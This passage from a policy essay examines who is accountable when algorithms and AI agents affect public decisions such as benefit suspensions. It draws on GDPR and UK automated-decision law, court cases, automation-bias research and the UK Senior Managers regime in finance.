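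Managers also largely determine the quality of the review. Suppose the careful review takes 20 minutes a case and the rushed one takes five. For 5,750 flagged cases, the careful review would take about 1,900 hours and the rushed one about 480. The difference is less than one employee's working year, and it determines whether another 2,970 innocent people lose their money. The person who set the five-minute limit would have much more to explain than the caseworkers who kept to it.

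### Where the law draws the line

European data protection law treats a decision differently depending on whether a person took part in it. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It makes exceptions for contracts, for explicit consent, and for decisions that a national or EU law authorises with suitable safeguards. A benefits agency would normally rely on the last of these. On a narrow reading, an agency could avoid the article altogether by involving a caseworker after the algorithm produces a score and before a payment is stopped.

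The EU Court of Justice's 2023 judgment in *OQ v Land Hessen*, better known as the SCHUFA ruling, made it harder to draw the line between an algorithm's output and human action. A lender had refused OQ a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, supplied negative information about her. SCHUFA told her the score and the general method, but kept the factors and their weights secret and said its clients made the actual decisions. According to the German court that referred the case, banks refused almost every applicant whose score was too low. The Court of Justice held that in such circumstances producing the score is itself a decision under article 22 of the GDPR, because the lender "draws strongly" on it.

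The court was worried about a gap in protection. If the score were only a preparatory step, SCHUFA would not have to explain it, because SCHUFA would not have decided anything. The bank might have to explain its refusal but could not, because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

This reasoning applies most clearly to a public body that receives scores from a supplier or another department. An agency that calculates its own scores has the information it needs to explain them, so the gap is smaller, although its caseworkers may rely on the scores as heavily as a bank does. The court also did not say how heavy the reliance must be. In the fraud example, careful reviewers stop the payment in 23% of flagged cases and rushed reviewers in 74%. The rushed reviewers rely heavily on the tool, but 74% is some way short of "almost all cases". An agency could therefore argue that its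 rushed review was real, even though it stopped payments to 3,465 innocent people.

Britain has since rewritten article 22. Under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it, and anyone assessing this must consider how far profiling produced the decision. Under article 22C, an organisation that takes a significant decision about somebody in this way must inform them and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Erskine-Fox notes that the new articles do not apply to decisions taken before they came into force in February 2026. Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision-making guidance* quotes the regulator describing a change from "a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards".

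If software stopped the woman's payment overnight, she would have all four safeguards. If a caseworker had genuinely considered her case, article 22C would give her none of them, although she could still use the ordinary benefits appeal. The agency therefore has to know whether its human review is meaningful to know what it owes her. The Act places this duty on the organisation rather than a named individual, but if the agency had a named official, that person would be the obvious one to make and defend the assessment.

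The Act does not define "meaningful". The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO, 2026), Britain's data protection regulator, consulted on draft guidance from 31 March to 29 May 2026. Its accompanying *ADM impact assessment* (2026) refers to evidence that organisations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently. Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment* advises employers that the human must be able to influence the decision before it takes effect and have the authority to change it. That is a sensible minimum, but a caseworker with five minutes and no access to the payslips could meet it.

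With Parliament's approval, the Secretary of State may also make regulations under which certain kinds of case do, or do not, count as having meaningful human involvement. This could give agencies certainty, but it could also protect a weak review from challenge. The Act already sets a lower standard for the intelligence services. Their decisions count as entirely automated only if the process gives no human an opportunity to accept, reject or influence them, so a decision would not count as entirely automated even if nobody ever used that opportunity.

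A Federal Court of Australia case, *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), raised the different problem of whether a computer-generated letter could be a decision at all. Joseph Pintarich owed the tax office about A$1.16 million, including some $335,000 in interest that he had asked it to cancel. An officer keyed details into a template for bulk letters and did not read the resulting letter before it went out. The letter said the office agreed to accept a lump sum of about $839,000, "inclusive of" estimated interest. Pintarich showed the letter to his bank, borrowed the money and paid on time. The tax office later said it had not decided about the interest, and then cancelled only a small part of it.

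All three judges thought the natural reading of the letter was that the lump sum would clear the whole debt, but two still ruled against Pintarich. They held that a decision to cancel interest needs both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward expression of that conclusion, and the officer had never reached a conclusion. He wrongly believed he lacked the authority to cancel so much interest.

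Justice Kerr dissented. He wrote that the expectation of a human mental process was fast becoming "an artefact of the past", and that agencies should not be able to disown what looks like a decision by pointing to what an officer privately had in mind. The majority thought such situations would probably be rare, but Kerr doubted this because agencies now depend so much on automation. The Tax Institute (2018) reported that the High Court refused to hear a further appeal that October.

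The majority did not rule out decisions by computers, and its ruling does not affect some Australian statutes that already treat a program's decision as the agency's own. Without such a statute, its reasoning creates a bad incentive, because the less officials consider an output, the more easily the agency can claim that it decided nothing. The Australian majority found no decision in a letter because no person had considered the question it appeared to settle, whereas the European court found a decision in a score before any person at the bank had considered it.

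Copeland's word "actions" deals with this better than either court's test, because the tax office undoubtedly sent the letter, whatever anyone was thinking at the time.

### Whether human review is real

Much of this law depends on what reviewers actually do. Research has found that they can fail both by accepting wrong outputs, which is called automation bias, and by rejecting correct ones.

Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, reviewed 35 studies with 19,774 participants, and some of the effects were very large. In an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions from an AI system. When the suggestions were wrong, accuracy fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among the most experienced.

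Only three of the 35 studies came from public administration, so applying the results to benefit offices requires some caution. But two conditions that made people rely too much on the AI are familiar, and an agency controls both. Cao and colleagues found that people were more influenced by the AI when they had less time to decide, and Agudo and colleagues found that people went along with its mistakes more often when they saw its answer before forming their own view.

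Romeo and Conti concluded that explanations often make a system more acceptable to its users without making decisions more accurate. Buçinca and colleagues had more success with designs that forced people to think, for instance by making them answer before they saw the AI's suggestion, but participants liked those designs less. Staff satisfaction is therefore a poor measure of whether a review works.

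One result in the review bears directly on Italy's rule. Kupfer and colleagues studied people who used an AI dashboard to select job applicants. Warning them that the AI could make errors led them to check its recommendations more thoroughly, but stressing their responsibility had no significant effect. This is only one experiment, but it gives some reason to doubt that making caseworkers responsible will by itself make them careful. A senior official has more options, because they can change how much time caseworkers have and what appears on the screen.

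Research on government decisions is more encouraging. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2022), in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, asked people in the Netherlands to act as school board members and choose which of three teachers to let go. Each teacher had a written evaluation from a human resources officer and a score predicting future performance. The teacher with the lowest score never had the worst evaluation. Half the participants believed an algorithm had produced the score, and the other half believed consultants had.

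Few participants followed the score. In the first experiment, with 605 people, 11.5% dismissed the lowest-scoring teacher when the score came from an algorithm and 11.9% when it came from consultants. A second experiment, with 904 people, also found no significant difference. It did show signs of a different bias, as participants of Dutch descent dismissed the lowest-scoring teacher 12.3% of the time when she had a Moroccan-sounding name and 8.6% when she had a typical Dutch one. That difference only just reached statistical significance, on a one-sided test.

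The third experiment tested 1,345 civil servants in February 2021, weeks after the Dutch government resigned over the childcare benefits scandal. The tax authorities had used an algorithm that treated nationality as a sign of risk. The civil servants were less likely to follow the score when it came from an algorithm, and less likely to dismiss the teacher with the Moroccan-sounding name. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc attribute both results to the scandal, which seems right, since many participants mentioned it. If the scandal was the cause, nobody can be sure how long the effect lasted.

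These results conflict with the radiology experiment less than they seem to. The participants saw a written evaluation next to the score that gave them reason to doubt it, and they had only three teachers to consider and no backlog. A caseworker who sees only "83, high risk" would have to look for the duplicated wages. The experiments suggest that people can overrule an algorithm when contrary evidence is easy to see, which is a good reason to display the wage records beside the flag.

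Overruling the algorithm does not always improve decisions, however. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied bail judges in a large American city who received a risk score and a recommendation for each defendant but could depart from the recommendation. Because cases were assigned to judges almost at random, the researchers could estimate what would have happened if the algorithm had chosen whom to release, keeping the share of defendants released the same. They then compared the judges' choices with the algorithm's by how many released defendants missed court or were arrested for a new crime.

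90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm would have when they overrode it, and nearly 70% did no better than random choice. On average, the judges' discretion raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%.

The remaining 10% did better than the algorithm, apparently because they used information it lacked and used it well. In a survey, they gave more weight to defendants' mental health, substance abuse and finances, while the weaker judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also became harsher towards low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which another defendant on release had been arrested for a serious violent offence.

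This is strong evidence against assuming that people improve decisions merely by being free to change them, but weaker evidence against reviewing benefit flags. A bail judge has to predict what somebody will do, and algorithms are often good at prediction. The caseworker in the woman's case has to find out whether she earned a month's wages once or twice, which a payslip would show. Human review is most likely to help when the reviewer has relevant facts that the algorithm lacks, as the best judges did.

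Ben Green goes furthest in arguing against reliance on human review. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examines 41 such policies and argues that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight required. In Green's view, the policies also make faulty algorithms seem safe and let agencies and suppliers shift the blame to front-line staff. Experiments by Green and Yiling Chen, as summarised by Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, found that people followed a risk score more readily when it rated a black defendant as high risk or a white defendant as low risk.

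Green proposed that an agency should have to justify using the algorithm, produce evidence that its planned form of oversight works, and submit both to democratic review before adoption. His conclusion about people's abilities is perhaps too sweeping, given the Dutch results and the best tenth of the bail judges. But he is right to demand evidence, and the demand would be fairly easy to meet. An agency could slip a few hundred old cases with known answers into its caseworkers' queue and measure what share of the innocent people they clear. Whether that share is 90% or 30% matters more to claimants than whether a human is in the loop, and a named official could reasonably be expected to know the figure.

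### When the output is the action

All of these reviews depend on a gap between the algorithm's output and the action that follows, and AI agents remove that gap. An agent is a system that pursues a goal by carrying out a series of steps in other software. A benefits agent might read a claim, look up the claimant's wages, infer undeclared earnings, suspend the payment and write to the claimant. Its output is the instruction that suspends the payment, so the output and the action are the same event.

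The threshold also becomes harder to find. Someone may have told the agent to suspend payments where undeclared earnings are "likely" without putting a number on it. The agent then applies its own standard, which could vary between claimants or change when the supplier updates the model. Piernot says logs often leave out the prompt and the retrieved documents, which may be the only record of why an agent acted.

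Giving the agent permission to act is still clearly a human decision. Somebody decided whether the agent could only read the payment system or also change it, how much money it could withhold, and whether it could act without approval. An agent that can only draft a suspension for a caseworker provides decision support. Once it can carry out the suspension, the agency is making fully automated decisions, even if nobody calls them that. The person who gave the agent that power is the natural choice to answer for how the agent uses it.

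Requiring a person to approve each suspension means that someone again decides each case, but if the requests arrive hundreds at a time, the approvals will resemble the rushed review. Delaying the suspension may work better. If the agent had to send its letter ten days before the payment stopped, the 4,950 innocent people in the fraud example would have time to send in a payslip, and the agency would have time to notice that thousands of them were complaining about the same thing.

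## What the official must understand before approving a system

Few senior officials could read the code behind the benefits score. If the agency used a large AI model instead, even the model's developers might not be able to explain why it picked out a particular claimant. Copeland still expected leaders to understand a system well enough before deploying it, and Australia expects the owners of high-risk uses to be able to identify and manage risks. Neither standard lists what these leaders or owners have to know.

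A reasonable standard would require the official to know the system's purpose, the data used to train it, its error rates for different groups, its known failures, its effects on people and how to stop it. An official can know all of this without understanding the code or the numerical weights that turn a claim into a score.

### What testing can show

If nobody can explain how a system works, staff can still test it by giving it cases and examining the outputs. This provides only some of the knowledge on the list.

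| What the official needs to know | What a test adds | What has to come from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Nothing | The agency's own decision about what the system is for |
| Training data | Hints, such as poor results for people missing from the data | A description from whoever built the system |
| Error rates by group | Most of the answer | Enough cases whose true answers are known |
| Known failures | Whether a suspected fault is real | Complaints, other users and the supplier's records |
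| Effects on people | Who would have lost money in a trial run | Appeals and interviews, which show what the loss did to them |
| Means of stopping it | How long a shutdown takes, if staff practise one | The authority to order it |
| Internal workings | Very little | The code, if the system is simple enough to read |

Error rates are the most useful thing a test can measure, provided the agency breaks them down by group. In the earlier fraud example, the tool wrongly flagged 5% of honest claimants. Suppose that one in eight honest claimants has more than one employer, and that the tool wrongly flags 12% of them and 4% of everyone else. The average is still 5%, so an official who saw only that figure would not know that honest claimants with more than one employer are three times as likely as others to be wrongly flagged, or that they make up 1,485 of the 4,950 honest claimants flagged.

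A small test gives only a rough estimate of the tool's error rate. If the tool wrongly flags 5 out of 100 honest claimants with several employers, the true rate for that group could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 11%. With 50 out of 1,000, the range narrows to roughly 4% to 6.5%. To establish who is honest, the agency would also need to investigate a random sample of the people the tool does not flag, as well as those it does. This would cost money and inconvenience some people who have done nothing wrong.

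Random samples often miss rare faults. If one claim in 500 contains a duplicated month of wages, a random test of 300 claims has about a 55% chance of including none of them. A tester who made up a claim with one month entered twice would find the fault at the first attempt. This takes no knowledge of the code, but somebody has to think of the fault, and people who have worked with payroll records are more likely to do so than the model's developers.

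The same method can show what influences a score. Staff can change only a claimant's nationality or postcode and see whether the score changes. With generative AI, they should run each claim several times, because the same claim may produce different answers.

Testing gives little assurance about kinds of case that nobody tried. An official can read a rule such as an income ceiling and know how it will decide every case, but nothing gives the same certainty about a large model. The amount of testing needed therefore depends on how much harm the system could do before anyone noticed a mistake. A model that drafts letters for staff to correct needs fairly little. It is easier to share Copeland's doubts about unexplained algorithms in child protection, where an agency might discover an untested kind of error only after it had taken a child from its parents.

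### The duty to inquire

English law already has a test of whether a public decision-maker knew enough, from *Tameside* (1977), a case about grammar schools, which select their pupils by ability. A newly elected council dropped its predecessor's plan to abolish these schools, so it had to select pupils before the school year began, while teachers were threatening not to cooperate. The Secretary of State for Education considered the change unreasonable and ordered the council to carry out the old plan, but the courts ruled against him.

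Lord Diplock, one of the judges, considered whether the minister had asked himself the right question and taken reasonable steps to get the information needed to answer it. The minister knew about the teachers' threat but had not found out whether the council could run a reasonably satisfactory selection without them.

*The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs* (Huq, 2026) argues that this duty covers officials who act on AI recommendations. Where AI materially influences a decision, the authority should inquire into the system's suitability and reliability as well as the facts of the case. The extent of this inquiry depends on the governing statute and how heavily the authority relies on the system. The duty would partly fill a gap in data protection law, since the safeguards in article 22C do not apply when a human is meaningfully involved.

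The duty suits the problem of automation bias well, because officials who follow a score without question skip the step that Lord Diplock's second question addresses. *Automation Bias and the Principles of Judicial Review* (2023) quotes a 1996 description of what these officials give up as "vigilant information seeking and processing".

Suppose the woman whose payment stopped went to court. On the first question, the caseworker should have asked whether she had undeclared earnings, not just whether her score was above 80. On the second, the obvious step in her case was to request a payslip. If Huq is right, the agency would also have to show what it knew about the score, such as how often the score flagged honest people. A caseworker with five minutes per file cannot find that out, so someone senior would have to do it once for all cases and again whenever the system changed.

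She might still lose, because the courts apply the duty leniently. Huq sets out the main cases. In *Plantagenet Alliance* (2014), a dispute over the reburial of Richard III, the court held that it is mainly for the authority to decide what inquiries to make. Even if further inquiries would have been sensible, a court will intervene only if no reasonable authority could have been satisfied that it had the information it needed. The missing information must therefore be important enough to make the decision irrational. *Balajigari* (2019) adds that the wider an authority's discretion, the more important it is to have the relevant information.

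An agency that had never measured how often its system wrongly flagged claimants, and stopped payments based almost entirely on the score, would struggle to pass this test. An agency that had run a single modest trial would probably pass, even if a better trial would have revealed the problem with claimants who have several employers.

Paul Craig, whose textbook on administrative law Huq discusses, doubts that such a lenient standard is enough where AI contributes significantly to a decision, and suggests closer review where fundamental rights are at risk. Huq replies that the existing standard is adequate, because information about a system becomes central to a rational decision once an authority relies substantially on that system. Courts would find Huq's approach easier to adopt because it needs no new threshold, but Craig's would protect claimants better. An authority that knows little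 about AI may sincerely believe it has asked enough questions, and the present standard requires only that a reasonable authority could hold that belief.

Making the duty depend on how much an agency relies on a score also gives the agency a reason to understate that reliance. A court could check the agency's account against its own figures. If reviewers stop the payment in 74% of flagged cases, as the rushed reviewers did in the fraud example, the agency would struggle to argue that the score was only one factor among many.

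Even a successful claim would not hold a named official accountable. Legal responsibility stays with the authority, which usually has to take the decision again. Many claims would never be brought, because people often do not know that AI has affected them (Joint Committee on Human Rights, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI*, 2026). Huq was also arguing that the duty should apply to AI systems themselves, which agencies cannot yet treat as settled law.

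### Senior managers in finance

British financial regulators examine what one senior person knew and did. The Senior Managers and Certification Regime has applied to banks since March 2016. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that oversees the soundness of banks and insurers, runs it with the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which oversees how firms treat customers and markets. When the UK government (2015) proposed extending these rules to the whole financial industry, it described two of the regime's main features: firms must document what each senior manager is responsible for, and those managers have a statutory duty to take reasonable steps to prevent regulatory breaches in their areas.

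The PRA's *Strengthening individual accountability in banking* (2026) explains who can hold a senior role and how firms may divide one. A regulator must first approve the person, who should be the most senior one responsible for the area. Two people of equal rank may share a role, but each is then accountable for all of it. As an exception, firms may split the operations and technology role among up to three people, provided that no responsibility is left uncovered and each person's statement of responsibilities makes their part unambiguous. If a manager is away for more than 12 weeks, any stand-in needs approval.

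The PRA's rules on shared ownership are much stricter than the Australian policy. Under the PRA's rules, if a director of data and a score's owner shared a role, neither could avoid questions by blaming the other.

The UK's rules for senior managers in financial firms are becoming lighter. The government's *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* repeats the aim to halve the burden on firms while keeping individual accountability robust. A Bill described in Simmons & Simmons' *SMCR+ View* (2026) would let the regulators accept notice of some appointments instead of approving them in advance.

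The "reasonable steps" part of the duty is the most relevant to what an official must understand. A manager does not breach the duty merely because something went wrong. Doyle Clayton's *How senior management in regulated finance can comply with dual regulation* calls the term deliberately flexible and lists some of what the FCA considers, including record keeping, oversight, and scrutiny and challenge.

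### The TSB fine

The best illustration is TSB's move to a new computer platform over a weekend in April 2018, though it had nothing to do with AI. Online, mobile and telephone banking failed at the bank, which had about 5.2 million customers. All 550 branches had problems, and some problems lasted for months. In April 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) fined Carlos Abarca, TSB's chief information officer at the time, £81,620, reduced from £116,600 because he settled. According to Macfarlanes' *PRA takes enforcement action under the Senior Managers & Certification Regime*, it was the first fine for an individual's conduct under that regime that the law firm knew of.

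Abarca's statement of responsibilities put him in charge of designing and managing the migration, so it was clear whom to ask. According to the PRA's *Final Notice* (2023), the direct causes of the failure were largely problems with configuration, capacity and coding. The PRA penalised him for how he dealt with the supplier, not for failing to spot those problems.

The supplier was SABIS, which belonged to the same Spanish banking group as TSB. On 5 April 2018 it wrote that it was confident the platform was ready, citing confirmations that its subcontractors had given or were expected to give. Some tests were unfinished, and the subcontractors' statements contained caveats and partly described what the companies expected to do rather than what they had done. Abarca nevertheless assured the board, in a single paragraph, that TSB could rely on the letter. The letter itself was not in the board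 papers. He had not checked whether SABIS had questioned its subcontractors, or made sure that TSB formally reassessed SABIS after earlier, smaller launches had problems.

Abarca had not been reckless, but the PRA found his conduct outside the range of reasonable responses for someone in his position. It accepted that he was instrumental in postponing the migration from its original date in 2017, and that he believed throughout that it would not happen until everything was ready.

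The standard is demanding, but an official can meet it without reading code. If a supplier writes that the benefits score is 95% accurate, the named official should ask which cases that figure is based on, who checked the result, what is still untested and why earlier trials went wrong. The board should see the supplier's letter as well as the official's summary of it.

The case is less helpful on how well a system must perform before it is approved. When a banking platform fails, customers can't get into their accounts, and TSB knew by Sunday that something was wrong. A score can run smoothly while flagging thousands of innocent people. Someone has to decide how many are too many, and the notice contains nothing to guide that decision.

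There are few other cases to learn from. According to JD Supra's *Former Chief Executive of Bank Fined*, the fine on Iain Hunter of Wyelands Bank was then only the third successful action against a senior manager under the regime's conduct rules, and the second on reasonable steps.

### Applying the regime to AI

The regulators considered making AI a separate responsibility but decided against it. *AI Governance Is Becoming a Named Accountability* (Noon, 2026) reports that the feedback to their consultation was against the idea. The regulators instead confirmed that whoever is accountable for a business area is also accountable for the AI used in it, so the manager in charge of retail lending is accountable for the lending algorithm. This fits a wider preference for rules that do not depend on technology. BCLP's *AI regulation in financial services* reports that the FCA restated this preference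 to Parliament's Treasury Committee.

The decision makes sense. A head of AI would know more about models, but the head of lending knows what a wrongly refused loan does to a customer and has the power to change how staff use the score. A separate role would also give the head of lending somebody to blame. Canada's choice of the assistant deputy minister in charge of the program follows the same logic, but Australia's accountable official does not. The drawback is that some managers will be answerable for AI without realizing it because, as Noon points out, nobody has to sign a new appointment letter.

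HCR Law's *FCA's AI regulation of industry impacts* (2026) records a complaint that it is unduly burdensome to hold managers accountable for AI systems they do not fully understand. The FCA considers the expectation reasonable. They may disagree less than it seems, because "fully understand" can mean different things. The complaint is justified if managers must trace how a model reached each answer, since nobody can do that. But managers should not use a model without knowing what it does to customers and how often it is wrong.

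In *AI and the future of retail financial services (The Mills Review)*, published on 6 July 2026, FCA executive director Sheldon Mills examined how AI could change retail finance by 2030. *FCA's Mills Review Charts a Course for AI-Enabled Retail Financial Services* (Kirk, Toms and colleagues, 2026) describes the review's five levels of AI autonomy. At the lowest, the person is an "operator" who asks AI for help. A "collaborator" works alongside AI, and a "consultant" gives guidance while AI leads. An "approver" signs off key steps in work that AI has prepared, and an "observer" only monitors what AI does.

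Mills found that the senior managers regime works well at the first three levels and recommended no new senior role, but he expected problems at the last two. If a model is opaque and its behaviour changes over time, it may become hard to tell which manager was responsible, or for that manager to show that they took reasonable steps. The caseworker who confirms a recommended suspension is already an approver, so a benefits agency could face these problems well before 2030.

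Freshfields' *From assistant to decision-maker* (2026) explains what Mills expected in practice. Firms should keep monitoring a model after launch instead of relying on one round of checks, because it may be updated continuously and may answer similar questions differently. They should be able to reconstruct the basis for an answer. They should also decide where a person must approve an action and what that person should see, with stricter controls where the action is risky or hard to reverse. For a named official, this makes approval provisional, because a test is evidence about the version tested and the model may since have changed.

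Mills suggested that the FCA give clearer guidance on reasonable steps. The Treasury Committee had already asked in January for practical guidance, by the end of 2026, on how much assurance a manager needs. *FCA Urged To Clarify AI Rules For Senior Managers* (Davidson, 2026) reported similar calls from lawyers that month. In October the regulator published examples of good and poor practice in *AI in financial services* (FCA, 2026). David Rundle, a partner at the law firm BCLP, argued in *AI exposes senior management accountability gap* (2026) that the findings did little to clarify what the regulator expects.

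Some of this uncertainty is unavoidable, since a test that depends on the circumstances cannot come with a complete list of answers. But lawyers who advise senior managers have identified a real gap, even though they have an interest in firmer rules. The regime's few cases on reasonable steps concern familiar tasks such as supervising a supplier and keeping records. A manager reading them would not learn how many wrong answers are tolerable or how often to retest a model that keeps changing. Law360's *FCA Poised To Crack Down On Industry-Wide AI Failings* reports that lawyers expect enforcement after the FCA found failings at more than 200 firms. If they are right, managers may learn what the standard requires from fines imposed on others.

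### When the supplier will not say

In a 2024 Bank of England and FCA survey of 118 financial firms, nearly half of those using AI only partly understood it (Finextra, *AI adoption in UK FS sector grows but understanding lags*).

These are firms' own descriptions, and a firm that only partially understands a product may still have tested it thoroughly. But nearly half is a large share in an industry where regulators can fine managers personally for not taking reasonable steps. Public bodies have no obvious reason to do better, and buying an algorithm instead of building it makes it harder to understand.

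A supplier may refuse to describe its training data or internal workings to protect trade secrets. An official can still vouch for the results of the agency's tests on its own recent claims. Older claims may have been in the training data, which would make the model look more accurate than it is. The official can also vouch for which version the agency tested, how staff will use it and how quickly they can switch it off. The official cannot honestly vouch that the training data were fair, that the model will work on untested kinds of claim, or that the next update will behave like the current version.

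A written approval should state what the official knows about the system's faults and what remains unknown. It might record that the tool wrongly flagged 12% of honest claimants with several employers, that nobody had tested it on claims from self-employed people, and that the supplier would not promise to announce updates. If the system later failed, a committee could see which risks the official had knowingly accepted. An official who is embarrassed to sign the record also has a reason to reconsider the system before launch.

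A supplier's secrecy does not by itself excuse a public body from checking a system for bias. In *Bridges* (2020), the Court of Appeal ruled against South Wales Police over live facial recognition, partly because the force had never satisfied itself that the software was free of racial or sex bias. The manufacturer had kept details of its training data confidential. The court thought this commercially understandable, but held that the force still had to meet its own duty under equality law.

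The named official remains accountable for a system bought from a developer, because the agency alone decided to use the tool on these claimants and could have waited, bought something else or kept the old process. The Joint Committee on Human Rights objected that powerful developers have far too much freedom to pass liability to the organisations using their systems, which often have fewer resources and are in a worse position to spot risks. It wanted responsibility to fall on whoever is best able to prevent the harm. That is a strong argument for putting legal duties on developers as well.

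That answer is weaker if every supplier withholds the same information, since one council is unlikely to change a large company's terms. Banks have the same problem, even with bigger budgets. In the Bank of England's *Summary of AI roundtables* (2026), participants said that contract negotiations were slow because AI providers were not always familiar with what regulated firms need, and several suggested that the Bank could bring the two sides together to agree minimum standards. Government could do the same for public buyers, for instance by barring departments from buying a scoring system unless the supplier provides error rates by group and notice of updates. It could start from the UK government's *Responsible AI in Recruitment*, which gives employers examples of acceptable evidence for a supplier's claims.

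Knowledge is also of little use to an official who cannot act on it. Crick (2026) argues in *Human rights in the loop* that people who review automated decisions need information, independence, genuine permission to act, and the practical power to do so in the time available. The same is true of whoever approves the system. If the agency has signed a five-year contract before the official sees any test results, the approval is a formality.

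### Where banks and public bodies differ

The finance regime depends on outside regulators who can approve managers, investigate them and fine them. No equivalent regulator oversees a public body's named official. A department could adopt clear statements of responsibilities, but without such a regulator nobody would check whether officials met them.

The PRA's concern is also narrower than a benefits agency's should be. It fined Abarca because his failings undermined TSB's resilience and contributed to the disruption of its services, which it treats as a matter of the bank's safety and soundness. A score that wrongly stops payments doesn't threaten a benefits agency's survival, so the FCA's interest in how firms treat their customers is a better model. Even so, people cannot leave a public service, as Copeland points out, and this is a reason to expect the official to understand a system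 better than a banker would have to.

A public official usually has less freedom than a bank's head of lending, who can often decline to use a model. A civil servant may be carrying out a policy that a minister has announced, with a savings target and a launch date attached. The official might understand that the score flags too many innocent people, advise against it and be overruled. Fining the official for the result would then be unfair, and a record that named only them would be misleading. When a minister wants spending that a British accounting officer cannot justify, the officer can ask for a written direction, which makes it clear that the minister took the decision. A named official who believed that a system was not ready could ask for the same thing.

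## How being answerable changes officials' choices

Copeland predicted that leaders who knew they would have to answer for a system would make sure they understood it before using it. Some surely would, but others might launch it without understanding it, hoping nothing goes wrong, or refuse to use it at all. Simple arithmetic shows how the same rule could produce all three responses.

### A model of the official's incentives

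Suppose an official is deciding whether to launch the benefits score. All the numbers in this example are invented. Launching is worth 10 to the official, who would get some of the credit for the savings, and refusing to launch is worth 0. The official's expected loss from a serious failure is p × c, where p is the chance of the failure and c is the penalty the official expects if it happens, including embarrassment and a stalled career as well as any formal sanction. Without a proper study, p is 0.2. A study cuts p to 0.05, but the effort and delay amount to a loss of 3 for the official.

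| Expected penalty (c) | Launch without a study | Study, then launch | Refuse | Best choice for the official |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 − 1 = 9 | 10 − 3.25 = 6.75 | 0 | Launch without a study |
| 40 | 10 − 8 = 2 | 10 − 5 = 5 | 0 | Study, then launch |
| 160 | 10 − 32 = −22 | 10 − 11 = −1 | 0 | Refuse |

With a penalty of 5, the official loses an average of 1 by launching without a study (0.2 × 5) and 3.25 by studying first (3 + 0.05 × 5), so the study is not worth doing. With a penalty of 40, the average losses are 8 and 5, so the official does the study. With a penalty of 160, even studying first brings an average loss of 11, which is more than the launch is worth, so the official does not launch.

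The study is worth doing for the official once c passes 20, because cutting p by 0.15 then saves the official more than 3. The official starts refusing once c passes 140. Copeland's prediction holds when c is between 20 and 140.

Officials respond to the penalty they expect. If half of all failures never reach a forum, an official who knows this will treat a penalty of 40 as 20, and both thresholds double, to 40 and 280. An official whose name is in a register that nobody reads has an expected penalty close to zero, even if the rule is sternly worded.

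A penalty encourages care only if the official can also learn something from a study. Suppose the supplier reveals so little that a study would leave p at 0.2. The official then launches without a study if c is below 50 and refuses to launch if c is above 50. No penalty would lead the official to do the study, because it wouldn't change p.

A "reasonable steps" test, like the one in British finance, changes the result. Suppose the official is penalised only if the system fails and they had not studied it properly. A careful official then pays 3 for the study and nothing more. Studying is the best choice for any penalty above 15, and no penalty, however large, gives the official a reason to refuse. This is a strong argument for the test, but it assumes that the forum can recognise a proper study. If a consultant's reassuring report cost only 1 and satisfied the forum but left p at 0.2, the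 official would buy the report, and one launch in five would still fail.

The model leaves out conscience. An official who cared about the woman whose payment stopped might do the study even without the threat of a penalty. The model also assumes that people calculate the consequences of their choices, so its predictions are worth checking against how people behave when someone holds them accountable.

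### Whether accountability makes people more careful

Much of the early evidence comes from flight simulators. *Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes one of the tasks. Students used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while watching a set of gauges, and half of them also had an automated aid that gave instructions. They knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges never were. Six times, the aid gave an instruction that the gauges contradicted. Students followed it about four of those six times on average, and only one never did. The aid still helped overall. Students with it responded correctly to about 89 events out of 100, compared with 84 for those without it.

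In *Automation bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested whether accountability makes professional pilots check automated systems more carefully. The accountability that the researchers imposed had no significant effect on the pilots' performance. But pilots who said they felt accountable for how they used the automation were more likely to double-check it and made fewer errors. This suggests that imposing accountability may not be enough to improve conduct.

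In *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias*, Burdick, Skitka and colleagues (1996) also found, in two groups of participants, that people who felt accountable showed less automation bias. *Decision Making In A High-Tech World* describes the same pattern among students and commercial pilots. These reports seem to come from one research programme, so together they are weaker evidence than three independent studies would be.

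The experiment did not randomly assign that feeling, so the feeling may not have caused the checking. A conscientious pilot probably both checks the instruments and feels accountable. Naming an official in a register is much more like the accountability that the experimenters imposed, which had no effect. But pilots already have their licences and several hundred lives to think about, so being asked to justify a simulated flight adds little pressure. An official who has never had to answer for an algorithm might respond more strongly when first asked to.

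The pilots also tended to "remember" seeing cues that they would have expected but that had not been there. Similarly, an official questioned two years after a launch may sincerely recall a test result that nobody produced, so the forum asking the questions should request records made at the time.

In *Check the box!* (2023), Kupfer and colleagues found no significant effect from stressing people's responsibility when they used a recruitment dashboard, but imposed accountability has worked better in some other experiments. They describe a flight simulation in which Skitka and colleagues reduced automation bias by making people responsible for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. What officials are responsible for may therefore matter as much as whether they are held responsible. For example, a senior owner who answers only for a launch date and a budget has little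 reason to worry about wrongly flagged claimants.

The alternatives to accountability had mixed results. Crews of two in the simulated cockpit were as prone to automation bias as people flying alone. Teaching people about the bias improved their performance, and in other experiments people relied less on a system after seeing it fail in training. A named official could arrange such training for caseworkers quite cheaply, using old cases in which the score was wrong.

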